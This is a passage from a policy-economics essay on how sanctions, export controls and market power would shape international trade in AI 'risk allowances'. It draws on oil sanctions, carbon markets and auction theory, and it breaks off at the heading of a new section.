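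Washington could use the same tools to stop India from selling allowances to China. It could threaten the bank that handled the payment, or put a tariff on Indian goods. It could easily detect a sale, because a central registry would record every one, whereas sellers of Iranian oil can disguise a cargo's origin. It would find the sale harder to punish if the two countries settled it in yuan through banks that did no American business. China's purchases of Iranian oil suggest how far a determined buyer can resist American pressure. CBS News' *If the U.S. wants to end the war with Iran* (2026) reports that analysts expect Iran to survive the latest sanctions unless Washington takes meaningful action against China too.

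### Export controls

Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. An allowance is a legal right, not a product, so current US rules probably wouldn't apply to its sale. But the US government could refuse chips to a country that sold allowances to China.

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 comes close to this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips that they know will go to a data centre, in any country, that supplies a lot of computing power to companies based in China or another state under an American arms embargo. The threshold is about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls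 on their own chip supply.

Allowances would create a similar loophole. American companies might move abroad to escape a tax on imported allowances, and a Chinese company could likewise rent computers in Malaysia. The Malaysian government could then hand in some of its own unused allowances for a fee. The US government would have no international sale to block, so it would also have to control access to the computers.

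The November rule is meant to do this by using the location of a customer's headquarters. It also covers intermediaries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that a licence may be needed even if the data centre's direct customer is from an unrestricted country, if that customer trains models for a Chinese company. A ban on selling allowances to China would need a similar provision, or a broker in a third country could buy them and pass them on.

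### China's tools

China first ordered companies to ignore American sanctions on May 2, 2026, when its Commerce Ministry told them not to comply with sanctions on five Chinese firms accused of trading in Iranian oil (Yilmaz, 2026, *China orders non-compliance with US sanctions on 5 firms*). Chinese banks now risk breaking Chinese law if they comply with the sanctions and facing American penalties if they don't, according to Macao News' *China shields firms from US sanctions, creating 'compliance squeeze' for banks*. A bank that handled payments for risk allowances could face the same risks. Such orders would help China keep its access to suppliers, but they offer little protection to a bank in Jakarta or Nairobi that needs dollars.

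China also uses export licences. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China has suspended the ban until January 27, 2027, but exporters still need licences and may not supply American military users. If China had allowances to spare, as most of the compute figures suggest it would, it could apply the same terms to them, for example by selling to an American company that makes chatbots but refusing one that works for the Pentagon.

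Beijing could also put pressure on other sellers. China produced 91 percent of the world's refined magnet rare earths in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). A country whose car industry needs them might hesitate to promise all its allowances to the United States. China greatly widened its rare earth controls in October 2025 and then suspended the new ones, currently until January 10, 2027, as The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports.

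### How AI policy already sorts countries

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers for access to advanced chips. Eighteen close allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, faced few limits. States under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could get almost none. Each remaining country, including India, Israel and Switzerland, had a cap equal to roughly 50,000 H100s over three years, with exceptions for small orders and approved operators. A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington.

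After protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. The tiers still show which countries Washington trusted when it had to assign each one to a tier.

Based on UN population figures, the eighteen allies would get roughly 8 of every 100 allowances. The arms-embargo list has 22 members, according to The Vanguard USA, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) shows that it includes large countries such as Iraq and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its members other than China would get about 9. The United States would get about 4 and China about 17, which leaves about 62 for the middle tier, the countries that Washington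 treated neither as close allies nor as adversaries.

The Trump administration has tried to win such countries over. Its American AI Exports Program, which the president ordered in July 2025, offers government support to groups of American companies that sell complete packages of chips, data centres and models abroad. A country that bought such a package would have more to lose by angering Washington, though it would not have to sell its allowances to the United States.

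Washington hasn't completely closed the chip market to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review in January. One of the conditions in the Federal Register limits shipments of a product to China to half the amount that goes to users in the United States. A similar rule for allowances would let China buy up to half as many as American companies.

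The November rule made access harder for several middle-tier countries. About 40 countries already needed licences for advanced chips, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil on the grounds that chips are likely to be diverted there. Together, these five countries have about 7 percent of the world's people. The United Arab Emirates had gained easier access earlier in the year, according to Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*. Under the November rule, chips sent to the Emirates need a licence unless everyone in the transaction has approval in advance.

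Relations between the two large powers could also affect which states are allowed to trade. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Neither of the official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) mentions national limits on AI or permit trading.

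Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods could eventually help them agree on risk estimates, which any trade in allowances would require. But their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, and in late November Washington announced plans for a new 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

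### What governments have done in carbon markets

Carbon markets already let governments refuse particular trades. Under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, one country can count emission cuts made in another towards its own target only if both governments authorise it. The selling country adds the same tonnes back to its own emissions, so only the buyer counts the cut. In the first such transfer, Switzerland received 1,916 tonnes of cuts from electric buses in Bangkok.

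If risk allowances followed the same rule, the American government could keep Iranian allowances out without a sanctions law, by declining to authorise their purchase. But it would have no say in a sale from India to China, because only the buyer's and seller's governments take part. To stop that sale, it would still have to pressure India or China.

Governments also need to know whether they can withdraw an authorisation. Rules that the parties agreed in 2024 protect emission cuts already transferred, unless the governments involved have specified otherwise. Buyers of risk allowances would need at least as much protection, since a developer cannot undo the risk of a training run if the seller's government withdraws its authorisation.

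The European Union has refused some foreign carbon credits altogether. From 2013, companies in its market could no longer use credits from projects that destroyed certain industrial gases, which were concentrated in China and India. It accepted credits from newly registered projects only if the projects were in the least developed countries. The EU gave environmental and development reasons, but the rules shut new Chinese projects out of the largest market for credits. Credit prices fell below one euro at around the same time, but there was already a large surplus, so we can't tell from the fall how much the exclusion lowered the price.

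The main buyers closed the market for Kyoto's national allowances in a simpler way. At the Doha climate conference in 2012, the European Union, Japan, Australia, Norway, Switzerland and two smaller states declared they would not buy surplus allowances carried over from the treaty's first period. This left Russia and Ukraine with almost no customers for their surplus, without sanctions or any change in who owned it.

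The effect of sanctions on carbon credits is poorly documented, and there doesn't seem to be a well-studied case in which they stopped a sale of Russian or Iranian credits. Russia had refused a target for Kyoto's second period, so it had little part in the market by the time the United States and Europe imposed sanctions in 2014. Iran registered few projects under the scheme for developing countries, but it is hard to say how much sanctions contributed because investment there faced other obstacles too.

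### Security arguments for blocking a sale

A government could object that the money would strengthen an enemy, since even a small share of a large market might pay for many missiles. Iran, for example, would hold about 1.1 of every 100 allowances. In the two-buyer case, which uses invented values, selling them at the competitive price would earn Iran about 52, or 2 percent of what all sellers earn.

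The buyer could put the money in an account that Iran may use only for food and medicine. The United States arranged this in 2023 for $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue held in Qatar, then blocked access to it after Hamas attacked Israel. Restricted accounts don't fully solve the problem, because a government that no longer has to pay for medicine can spend more on weapons. But an American ban on buying Iran's allowances doesn't solve it either if China buys them instead.

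A more serious objection is that an allowance lets a rival carry out a dangerous training run. The cap limits total risk whoever the buyer is, but this will not reassure a government that fears losing its lead, because it cares about what its rival can build. Two projects with the same estimated risk could have very different military value.

Such a government could attach conditions to trades. The American chip rule exempts computing power used exclusively for commercial recommendation systems, which suggest products or videos. Regulators could likewise allow Chinese purchases for projects open to inspection and refuse them for secret or military ones. China would probably ask for the same right over American purchases.

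A total ban might also drive China out of the agreement. In the two-buyer case, China gains only about 93 from buying 9.7 allowances at the competitive price. Using as much as it liked outside the agreement would be worth 1,089, before any cost of leaving. Losing access to the market would therefore make leaving only slightly more attractive financially. The political effect could be much larger, because China would be obeying a worldwide cap under rules that let its rival buy allowances but barred China from buying them.

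Finally, a government might worry that sellers would come to depend on its rival. A poor country that earned a fifth of its public revenue from allowance sales to Beijing might hesitate to vote against China at the United Nations. Allowance sales create less dependence than a telephone network or a data centre, since the seller needs no spare parts or software updates from the buyer, only another customer the next year. Blocking sales to China would leave the country dependent on Washington instead, so concern about dependence is a reason to keep both buyers in the market.

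### Captive and open sellers

The table sorts the 59 idle allowances in the running example in three ways. It assumes that the eighteen allies need all of their own allowances, and that embargoed states and the five countries added in November need none of theirs. Figures are rounded.

| Rule for sorting | Could sell only to China | Could sell only to the United States | Could sell to both |
|---|---|---|---|
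| Only comprehensive American sanctions matter | 2 | almost none | 57 |
| Arms-embargoed states sell only to China, the eighteen allies only to the United States | 9 | almost none | 50 |
| The same, and Washington keeps the five added countries from selling to China | 9 | 7 | 43 |

The allies barely appear in the table because they have their own AI industries. If the United States wanted many countries to sell only to it, it would have to find them among poorer and less closely aligned countries. It could count on Taiwan and perhaps the dozen or so states that recognise Taiwan, since China might refuse official dealings with them, but they would have few allowances to spare.

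I expect the number of allowances captive to China to fall between the first two rows. Russia and Belarus would probably join Cuba, Iran and North Korea, which would raise the total to between 3 and 4 if none of the five used any of its own allowances. The full arms-embargo list almost certainly includes too many countries. Iraq is on it, for instance, but American companies have long bought Iraqi oil and could presumably buy Iraq's allowances. North Korea might not be able to sell even to China, because UN sanctions already restrict much of its trade.

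If China turned out to be a net seller, the states in the first column would have no large customer. China would also need Washington's permission to sell its surplus to American companies. That surplus would be between 0 and 7 allowances on the compute figures, so the United States could refuse without giving up much.

A country's eligibility to trade could change from one year's allowances to the next. In little more than a year, Syria went from comprehensive sanctions to being taken off the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. American officials also disagree among themselves about how strict to be, so a forecast based on the rules of late 2026 may be out of date after the next trade deal.

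India matters most, because it would hold about 17 of the idle allowances, more than all the captive sellers in any row of the table. It cooperates with the United States on defence and has a disputed border with China, so it might agree to sell only to American buyers if the price were good. The United States would find it harder to force India to do so. It put an extra 25 percent tariff on Indian goods in August 2025 because India was buying Russian oil, but India kept buying it for months.

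## How limits on trading partners change the price

A captive seller's bargaining position depends partly on how many other sellers its buyer can turn to, and on whether those sellers could sell to anyone else. Economists study this with networks in which two traders can do business only if a link connects them. The link might be a long business relationship or, for risk allowances, the absence of a ban.

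### Trade between linked pairs

In *A Theory of Buyer-Seller Networks*, Kranton and Minehart (2001) give every seller one unit of a good and let every buyer want one. The sellers all hold auctions at the same time, with the price rising from zero in all of them together. Buyers drop out when the price reaches what a unit is worth to them. Each successful buyer pays what the unit was worth to the buyer who would otherwise have got it. If a seller can deal with only one buyer, no other buyer can push its price above zero.

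Their earlier article, *Competition for goods in buyer-seller networks* (2000), identifies prices at which no linked buyer and seller would both gain by dropping their present deals and trading with each other, without assuming an auction. Often a range of prices meets this condition, and the auction leads to the lowest. The main result is that a trader's price depends on the alternatives open to it, to its partners, and to traders further along the chain.

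In a small example, buyers A and B each want one allowance, which is worth 1 to them, and three sellers each have one idle allowance. Seller 1 can deal only with A, seller 3 only with B, and seller 2 with both. Kranton and Minehart call prices competitive if every buyer picks the cheapest seller it can reach, no buyer passes up an allowance that costs less than it is worth to them, and a seller left without a customer has a price of zero. In this example, all three prices must be zero.

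To prove this, we first show that both buyers will buy. If A didn't, seller 1 would have no customer, so its price would be zero, and A would want to buy at that price. The same reasoning applies to B and seller 3. The buyers take one allowance each, so one of the three sellers has no customer and its price is zero.

If seller 2 is left over, either buyer could have had its allowance for nothing, so neither pays anything. If seller 1 is left over, A must be buying from seller 2, and it pays nothing because it could have bought from seller 1 instead. B could also have bought from seller 2 for nothing, so it pays seller 3 nothing. If seller 3 is left over, the same argument applies in reverse, starting with B.

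Seller 2 gains nothing here from being able to sell to both buyers. If a government forbids seller 2 to sell to B, A still pays nothing, because it can choose between sellers 1 and 2. But B can then buy only from seller 3, and any price between 0 and 1 is possible, so the ban benefits seller 3.

Corominas-Bosch (2004), in *Bargaining in a network of buyers and sellers*, studies larger networks in which the two sides take turns making offers. Sadler's *Economics of Networks Networked Markets*, a set of MIT lecture slides, explains how to work out who gets the gains from trade. The first step is to find any two or more sellers who can reach only one buyer between them, then any three or more who can reach only two, and so on. In these groups the buyers keep the whole gain. Where buyers outnumber the sellers they can reach, the sellers keep it, and the remaining traders split their gains about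 evenly. Counting a trader's own links isn't enough to find its bargaining power, and the economist Manea calls it implausible that this power depends simply on the relative number of links.

Charness, Corominas-Bosch and Frechette tested this theory in the laboratory in *Bargaining and Network Structure* (2005). In one group, two sellers competed for a single buyer. In another, two sellers faced two buyers. The experimenters then added one link between the groups. In theory, linking a seller in the first group to a buyer in the second would leave all four sellers with very little, because they would then be competing for three buyers. Linking the first group's buyer to a seller in the second would change nothing.

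The results usually changed in the predicted direction, even for people whose own links had stayed the same. But participants with only one link received significantly less than others, including in positions where the theory predicted no difference. The experimenters suggest that having a single partner may make people nervous. Captive states might also accept less than they could get.

Kranton and Minehart also prove that when a seller gains a new customer, its existing customers never benefit and may lose. If India already sold to the United States and gained the right to sell to China, the United States would be either worse off or unaffected.

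These models assume each buyer wants a single unit, so they leave out a buyer's ability to lower the price by buying less. This matters for allowances because the United States, with dozens to buy, has that ability.

### Splitting the sellers in the two-buyer case

Suppose that in the two-buyer case sanctions on both sides divide the sellers completely. Holders of 29 idle allowances can sell only to the United States, and holders of the other 30 can sell only to China. (All values are invented, as before.) The United States ends up with 33 allowances, including its initial 4, and China ends up with 47. If both buyers take the price as given, sellers to the United States receive 100 − 33 = 67 per allowance, and sellers to China receive 100 − 2 × 47 = 6.

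The United States has 20.3 fewer allowances than it would have in an open market. The first of them would be worth 61 more there than in China, and the difference falls steadily to zero, so the waste is

½ × 20.3 × 61 ≈ 620.

Under a milder division, each buyer has 15 captive allowances, which can be sold only to it, and another 29 are open to any buyer. China gets its 15 captive allowances and ends up with 32, the last of which is worth 36 to it. The United States outbids China for all 29 open allowances and ends up with 48, the last of which is worth 52 to it.

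| Buyers take the price as given | All 59 open | 29 and 30 captive | 15 and 15 captive, 29 open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price paid by the United States | 46.7 | 67 | 52 |
| Price paid by China | 46.7 | 6 | 36 |
| Sellers receive | 2,753 | 2,123 | 2,828 |
| Gain to the United States | 1,217 | 421 | 968 |
| Gain to China | 93 | 900 | 225 |
| Waste | 0 | 620 | 43 |

The complete split is a poor way to hold China back, because China gets more allowances than the United States does, at less than a tenth of the price. In the milder division, sellers as a group earn slightly more than in an open market. Sellers who can sell only to China receive 10.7 less per allowance, but the other 44 allowances sell for 5.3 more each.

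In an open market, the two governments can use their market power to hold the price near zero only if both restrain their buying. If sanctions split the market completely, each government becomes a monopsonist, the only buyer in its own market, and can do this alone by setting its import limit slightly below the number of allowances its own sellers have. Both prices then fall to almost zero, and the sellers lose almost all of the 2,123. The waste is still 620, but the United States gains about 2,364 and China 1,080, so both do better than under open competition.

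In the milder division, if each government can pay its captive sellers a separate price, it will pay them almost nothing. But an open seller can turn down any American offer below about 36, because China would pay that much for a thirty-third allowance. The United States therefore has to pay about 36 each if it wants all 29.

The United States might not want to buy all 29 open allowances. Each one it leaves to China lowers what China would pay for the next by 2. If China takes the price as given, the United States does best to buy only 20.6 of them, at 19.2 each. It would buy all 29 only if it valued keeping an allowance from China at 42 or more. If both governments held to import limits, open sellers would get almost nothing too. Open sellers can therefore get 36 per allowance when the two powers really compete to buy from them.

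China's offer for an open allowance also depends on how many captive ones it already has. One more allowance would be worth only 6 to China if it had 30 captive ones, but 58 if it had 4. An open seller is therefore worse off when its rivals are captive to its second-choice buyer than when they are captive to a different buyer.

Existing sanctions fall far short of splitting the market completely. Under the rules of late 2026, at most about 9 of the idle allowances would be captive, meaning they could be sold only to China, and China would buy 9.7 in an open market anyway. If the buyers took the price as given, China would buy all the captive allowances and a few open ones, every seller would receive a price of 46.7, and nothing would be wasted. Sanctions on this scale would hurt captive sellers only if China used its market power against them.

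The right to choose its buyers could be worth a lot to a large seller. If India held 17 of the 29 open allowances, it would earn between about 330 and 610 from them, depending on whether Washington limited its purchases. If India promised to sell only to American buyers and got nothing in return, it might earn almost nothing. It should therefore ask for a guaranteed price before making such a promise.

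### Russian oil

Oil is the best available test because sanctions have recently cut large sellers off from some of their customers. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union banned most imports of Russian crude, and Russia sent much of it to India instead. In *The Impact of the 2022 Oil Embargo and Price Cap on Russian Oil Prices*, Kilian, Rapson and Schipper (2024) estimate that by March 2023 the embargo had cut the price Russia received for Urals, its main export grade, by $32 a barrel relative to January 2022.

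Nearly half of the discount on Russian oil came from the longer voyage. In a model of the world oil market, the other $17 came from India's stronger bargaining position. Part of the discount was therefore a real cost, like the waste in the example, and the rest was a transfer from Russia to its remaining customers. This split is less certain than the discount itself because it comes from a model.

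The discount at Russian ports was almost as large in November 2026, but this time shipping costs accounted for nearly all of it. According to Interfax's *Российская нефть в ноябре дешевеет на всех направлениях* (2026), which reports figures from the price agency Argus, Urals at the Baltic port of Primorsk averaged $29.84 below the North Sea benchmark in the first half of the month. Delivered to western India, it was only $1.52 below, so Indian refiners were paying close to the world price. Kommersant's *Конкуренция разогнала дисконты* (2026) puts the cost of shipping a barrel from Primorsk to India or China at $28.60 to $32.70.

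India's bargaining power had apparently faded, although Russia still had few large customers. War in the Persian Gulf had made other oil scarce for much of 2026, and China was also buying. In the week to November 6, Urals crude delivered to Shandong, China, cost about $20 more than Urals delivered to western India. Freight explains little of that gap, but Shandong refiners were also rushing to use import quotas that expired at the end of the year.

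### The price cap

The G7 countries and their allies tried to push down the price of Russian oil by agreeing on a cap. Western companies could keep shipping and insuring Russian oil bound for other countries only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. The US Treasury wanted to keep the oil flowing while limiting what Russia earned from it.

*Quantity restrictions and price discounts on Russian oil* (2022) calls a coordinated discount "essentially equivalent to a buyers' cartel". It estimates that a 20 percent discount would cost Russia $152 million a day, while a 20 percent cut in its exports would cost it $59 million a day in the first year. Importers would gain from the discount, and India would gain the most.

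The cap achieved much less. Kilian and colleagues find that it had a negligible effect on Russia's export price once it had allowed Western companies to carry the oil to Asia. Its main cost to Russia was the money spent on a "shadow fleet" of tankers that could operate without Western services. Prices later rose far above the cap's original level. Interfax reports that the price Russia uses to tax its oil producers averaged $101.46 a barrel in October 2026.

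One reason is that the cartel's members were no longer the main buyers. They had banned most Russian oil from their own markets and tried to set the price that others paid. India never had to join, and the US Treasury Secretary, Janet Yellen, said it could buy as much Russian oil as it wanted outside the cap, according to a November 2022 Reuters report listed in *Bystander on the Fence* (2026), a paper on sanctions when some countries stay neutral. A cartel of the United States and China would control nearly all purchases of risk allowances, so the failure of the oil cap is weak evidence of whether theirs would work.

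### Iranian oil

Iran is closer to a captive seller. China takes about 90 percent of its oil exports, according to Business Standard's *Iranian crude prices slashed as more shipments exit Strait of Hormuz*. Before the 2026 war, Iranian Light sold in China for $10 a barrel below Brent, the usual benchmark. In April the United States temporarily waived sanctions on Iranian oil already at sea, which allowed India to order its first Iranian cargo in seven years. That week at least two Chinese refiners paid $1.50 to $2 above Brent, according to Business Standard's *China's independent refiners buy Iran oil at premiums to Brent for 1st time* (2026).

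The swing of about $12 when a second buyer appeared fits the theory, but too much else was happening for it to count as proof. Brent had just fallen 13 percent in a day, the Strait of Hormuz was largely closed, and Beijing had given the refiners new import quotas. By June, after an interim peace deal had let Iran ship more oil, Iranian oil was selling at $2.50 to $5 below Brent. In July the discount was only $2 to $3, while competing crudes sold at $5 to $8 below Brent, according to IranOilGas Network's *Iran's oil sales slow as Chinese refiners turn to cheaper Middle East crude*. Iran's limited choice of buyers evidently didn't always make its oil the cheapest on offer.

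Even the $10 discount was small compared with the near-zero price that the model predicts for captive allowances. Most of Iran's Chinese customers are independent refiners, who compete with each other for cargoes. If the Chinese government bought on behalf of all of them, Iran would probably get a much lower price. Iran can also keep oil in tankers or in the ground and sell it later, while a state whose allowances expire in December could not wait like this. ABP Live's *Why Iran Is Offering China Discounted Oil* reports that more than 50 million barrels were sitting idle on ships around June.

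### Resale through other countries

Traders find ways around oil sanctions. Officially, China has imported no Iranian crude since 2022, because traders often relabel the cargoes as Malaysian. Indian refineries have also made diesel from Russian crude and sold some of that diesel in Europe.

Resale could undo much of the damage from a split market. In the complete split, a broker could buy an allowance for 6 from a state that can sell only to China and sell it for 67 to an American company. Suppose moving one allowance costs 10, including the risk of getting caught. Competing brokers would move 17 allowances, lowering the American price to 50 and raising the Chinese price to 40. The remaining misallocation would cost only about 17, though getting around the rules would cost the brokers 170. If only a few brokers have the right connections, they will keep most of the profit.

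A central registry would make simple relabelling very difficult if every allowance carried a serial number and the name of the state that first received it. An American regulator could then refuse an Iranian allowance even after it had passed through five other countries. If the registry issued allowances without any mark of origin, nobody could tell after a resale which ones came from a sanctioned state. There seems to be no study of how well sanctions work on permits that a registry tracks.

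Swaps would be harder to stop. Germany, for example, needs allowances for its own developers. It could buy Iranian allowances, hand those in at home, and sell its German ones to the United States. American companies would then have more allowances to use, even though none of them came from Iran. In the running example, countries other than the United States and China use 20 allowances, and most of those with AI industries are American allies. Swapping all 20 would almost entirely undo even the complete split, leaving the United States with 53 allowances and China with 27.

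The registry would show what Germany had done, and Washington could threaten it with secondary sanctions or refuse to accept German allowances for the rest of the year. But Washington would then have to examine which allowances every supplier handed in at home, and punish some of its closest allies for filling American orders. China would face the same problem if it tried to keep its suppliers' allowances from reaching the United States.

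Swaps and resale would in effect let captive sellers reach other buyers, which would protect them from a buyer with no competitors. But swaps and resale would not force Washington and Beijing to bid against each other. If both governments kept their import limits and the price was near zero everywhere, a broker would have no price difference to exploit.

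## Rules that would limit market power

Resale cannot help the sellers when both large buyers hold the price near zero everywhere. The agreement that created the allowances could still include rules that help them, and the simplest would be a legal minimum price.

### A reserve price

Suppose nobody in the one-buyer case (all values are still invented) may sell an allowance for less than 37. The United States then gains nothing by buying less, because each allowance costs 37 whether it buys 30 or 59. The fifty-ninth is worth exactly 37 to it, so it buys all 59, and the sellers receive 2,183, as they would under competition.

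A minimum wage can work the same way. If the law already requires the higher wage, a dominant employer no longer has to raise everyone's pay to attract one more worker, so employment can rise. A price floor can't increase trade in the one-buyer case, because the United States already buys every idle allowance. But if the sellers have some use for the allowances themselves, a floor of 24.7 raises American purchases from 59 to the competitive level of 71.3 and removes the waste of 228.

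| Floor, one-buyer case | Allowances sold | Sellers receive | Left unsold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59 | 590 | 0 |
| 27 | 59 | 1,593 | 0 |
| 37 | 59 | 2,183 | 0 |
| 48 | 48 | 2,304 | 11 |
| 59 | 37 | 2,183 | 22 |
| 80 | 16 | 1,280 | 43 |

A floor of 48 gives the same result as a cartel of all the sellers. Above 59, the sellers earn less than they would under competition. Setting the floor too low is worse for them than setting it too high. A floor 10 below the competitive price costs them 590, while a floor 10 above it earns them an extra 120. For the United States, setting the floor too high would be worse, because a higher floor means fewer allowances and a higher price for each.

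A price floor is hard to set because nobody outside the United States knows what allowances are worth there. If American developers valued their *q*th allowance at 120 − *q*, the competitive price would be 57, and a floor of 37 would leave the sellers with 1,180 less than they would receive at that price. If they valued it at 80 − *q*, the competitive price would be 17, and the same floor would leave 20 of the 59 allowances unsold.

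The international body couldn't safely learn the right floor from American purchases either. Suppose it lowers the floor whenever some allowances go unsold. With a floor of 37, the United States could deliberately buy 50 allowances one year instead of 59. The nine it gave up would have been worth between 37 and 46 each, so after subtracting what they would have cost, it would lose only 40.5. The body would conclude that the right floor was 28, and the United States would then save 531 every year.

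A schedule fixed in advance avoids this trick, and existing carbon markets use one. In the market that California shares with Québec, the floor is $27.94 per tonne in 2026, up from $25.87 in 2025, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Auction Notice* (2026). Unsold allowances return to auction only after two auctions in a row have ended above the floor, so buyers can't force a quick clearance sale by staying away.

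In February 2026, California's auction sold all of its roughly 55 million current allowances at exactly the floor price of $27.94, according to the environmental group EDF (2026). The May auction sold out at less than a dollar above the floor, according to *California carbon market rises slightly before pivotal CARB vote* (von Kaenel, 2026). In May 2025, however, some allowances found no buyer at the minimum price. A floor can therefore set the price without preventing allowances from selling, though it sometimes leaves some unsold. But Californian companies have a reason to buy now because they can save allowances and know that the floor will rise. They wouldn't have that reason if allowances expired every year.

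The price floor matters much less in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market for power stations in several north-eastern American states. The floor is due to be $9 in 2027 and to rise by 7 percent a year, while allowances sold for $22.25 at an auction in September 2025. A low floor does little harm there because dozens of bidders push the price above it. A single buyer would have no rivals to bid the price up, so allowances would sell at the floor.

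California's floor applies only to auctions, but a floor for risk allowances would also have to cover private sales, or sellers would undercut each other outside the auction. The registry could refuse to record a sale below the floor. It would have more trouble detecting a sale in which Washington paid 37 and recovered part of the money by cutting aid to the seller or charging it more for weapons.

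A floor in the treaty would also need American consent. With a floor of 37, the United States would rather leave the agreement unless leaving cost it at least 2,868. A lower floor would be easier to agree on, and even a floor of 20 would be worth 1,180 to the sellers, who might otherwise get almost nothing.

### One auction for all sellers

States could hand their idle allowances to a central auction and all receive the auction price, instead of making private deals. In such a consignment auction, somebody else runs the sale, but the sellers keep the proceeds.

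California has a consignment auction for emissions allowances. The state gives electricity and gas utilities free allowances, which then go into the quarterly auction alongside those the government sells. Every winning bidder pays the same price, and the utilities receive that price for their allowances, according to CARB's *Detailed Auction Requirements and Instructions* (2024). Under the *California Code of Regulations*, utilities consign allowances from a "limited use" account. The registry for risk allowances could put idle allowances in similar accounts and allow them to leave only through the auction.

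An auction with a single price would mostly help the weakest sellers. In private deals, a large buyer can start with the governments that need money most urgently and leave the stubborn ones until last. If the United States bought 42 allowances for almost nothing and then paid India 20 each for its 17, India would do much better than the other sellers. In a single-price auction, a small state earns as much per allowance as India does. Sellers can also see what the others were paid, which makes the next negotiation easier for a small finance ministry.

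However, a single price brings back the waste in Hahn's model, which disappears if a buyer can pay each seller a separate price. An auction also can't by itself stop a lone bidder from offering almost nothing and winning everything, and two bidders may settle into a pattern of low bids. A consignment auction therefore needs a reserve price, and the two rules work much better together than either alone.

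A large buyer might even skip the auction, and Montero shows why this can be profitable. Suppose, with new invented values, that one large buyer and a group of small ones each value their *q*th allowance at 100 − *q*, and that 100 allowances are for sale. If everyone bids honestly, each side gets 50 at a price of 50, and the large buyer gains 1,250. If the large buyer doesn't bid, the small buyers get all 100 for almost nothing, because they place almost no value on the last few. The large buyer can then buy 33.3 from them at 33.3 each and gain 1,667.

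This would be harder with risk allowances because the smaller buyers need so few. The Gulf states and South Korea would have to buy dozens of allowances they couldn't use and trust Washington to take them later. With a reserve price, they would have to risk a lot of money to do this.

Regulators also try to stop bidders from coordinating. CARB forbids bidders to reveal whether they will take part, how they plan to bid or what they bid in the past, and their advisers must promise under penalty of perjury not to share this information. An independent monitor watches the auctions and later trading. In RGGI's September 2025 auction, 47 bidders sought 2.8 times the 15.2 million allowances initially on offer, and Potomac Economics' *Auction 69 Market Monitor Report* (2025) found no material evidence of collusion or manipulation.

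That is good evidence that a carefully run auction works with 47 bidders, but little evidence of how one would work with two. Montero's review of permit markets up to 2009 likewise found no market power worth worrying about, so these rules have rarely been tested on the problem they would have to solve here. It is also hard to imagine anyone prosecuting the American and Chinese governments for discussing their bids, and the AI talks they agreed to hold in 2026 would give them many chances to do so.

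### Montero's auction with rebates

*A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons* (Montero, 2008) proposes a more ingenious way to make large buyers bid honestly. After an ordinary uniform-price auction, each bidder gets back part of its payment, so that it ends up paying what its permits would have been worth to the other bidders.

In the example with one large buyer and a group of small ones, the large buyer wins 50 allowances and first pays 2,500. The small buyers also have 50. If they had received the large buyer's 50 as well, the value of each extra allowance to them would have fallen from 50 to zero, for a total of 1,250. The large buyer therefore gets 1,250 back and pays 1,250 overall.

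The large buyer can't gain by bidding below its true value. A lower bid no longer reduces what it pays for the allowances it still wins, because that payment depends only on the other bids. Bidding lower would only make it lose allowances worth more to it than they cost. It also gains 2,500 by bidding honestly, so it has no reason to stay away and buy later.

In the one-buyer case, however, the United States bids honestly, the auction ends at a price of 37, and the United States then gets all 2,183 back, because nobody else would have got any value from the 59 idle allowances. Montero notes that a cartel of all bidders would likewise get the whole of a fixed supply at a price of zero, with no loss of efficiency. That hardly matters to a government that wants to control pollution cheaply, but it is a fatal defect in a scheme that is supposed to pay people for bearing a risk.

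A rival bidder helps the sellers less than one might expect. In the two-buyer case, the United States would win 49.3 allowances and pay what China would lose by not having them. China could use only another 23.3, even if they were free, so the United States would pay 544, or about 11 per allowance. China would win 9.7 allowances and pay what they would have been worth to the United States, about 404, or 42 each. The sellers would receive 949 in total, roughly a third of the 2,753 they would earn under competition.

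More bidders would help a great deal. Montero finds that the rebates shrink quickly as the number of bidders grows. Suppose five equal American companies bid separately in the one-buyer case. If one of them dropped out, the other four would put its allowances to fairly good use, so each has to pay about 30 per allowance. The sellers then receive 1,748, or 80 percent of the competitive amount. This works only if Washington lets the companies bid for themselves instead of buying on their behalf.

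No government seems to have used the auction. Montero tested it on paper with five polluters on the Bío-Bío River in Chile. It would have cut the annual cost of reducing pollution to $3.8 million, from $11.7 million under a uniform limit. The rebates would have come to about 23 percent of what the polluters first paid, close to the 20 percent in the example with five American companies. They would have ranged from $38 for a small sewage plant to $578,000 for a paper mill.

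### Limits on buying and holding

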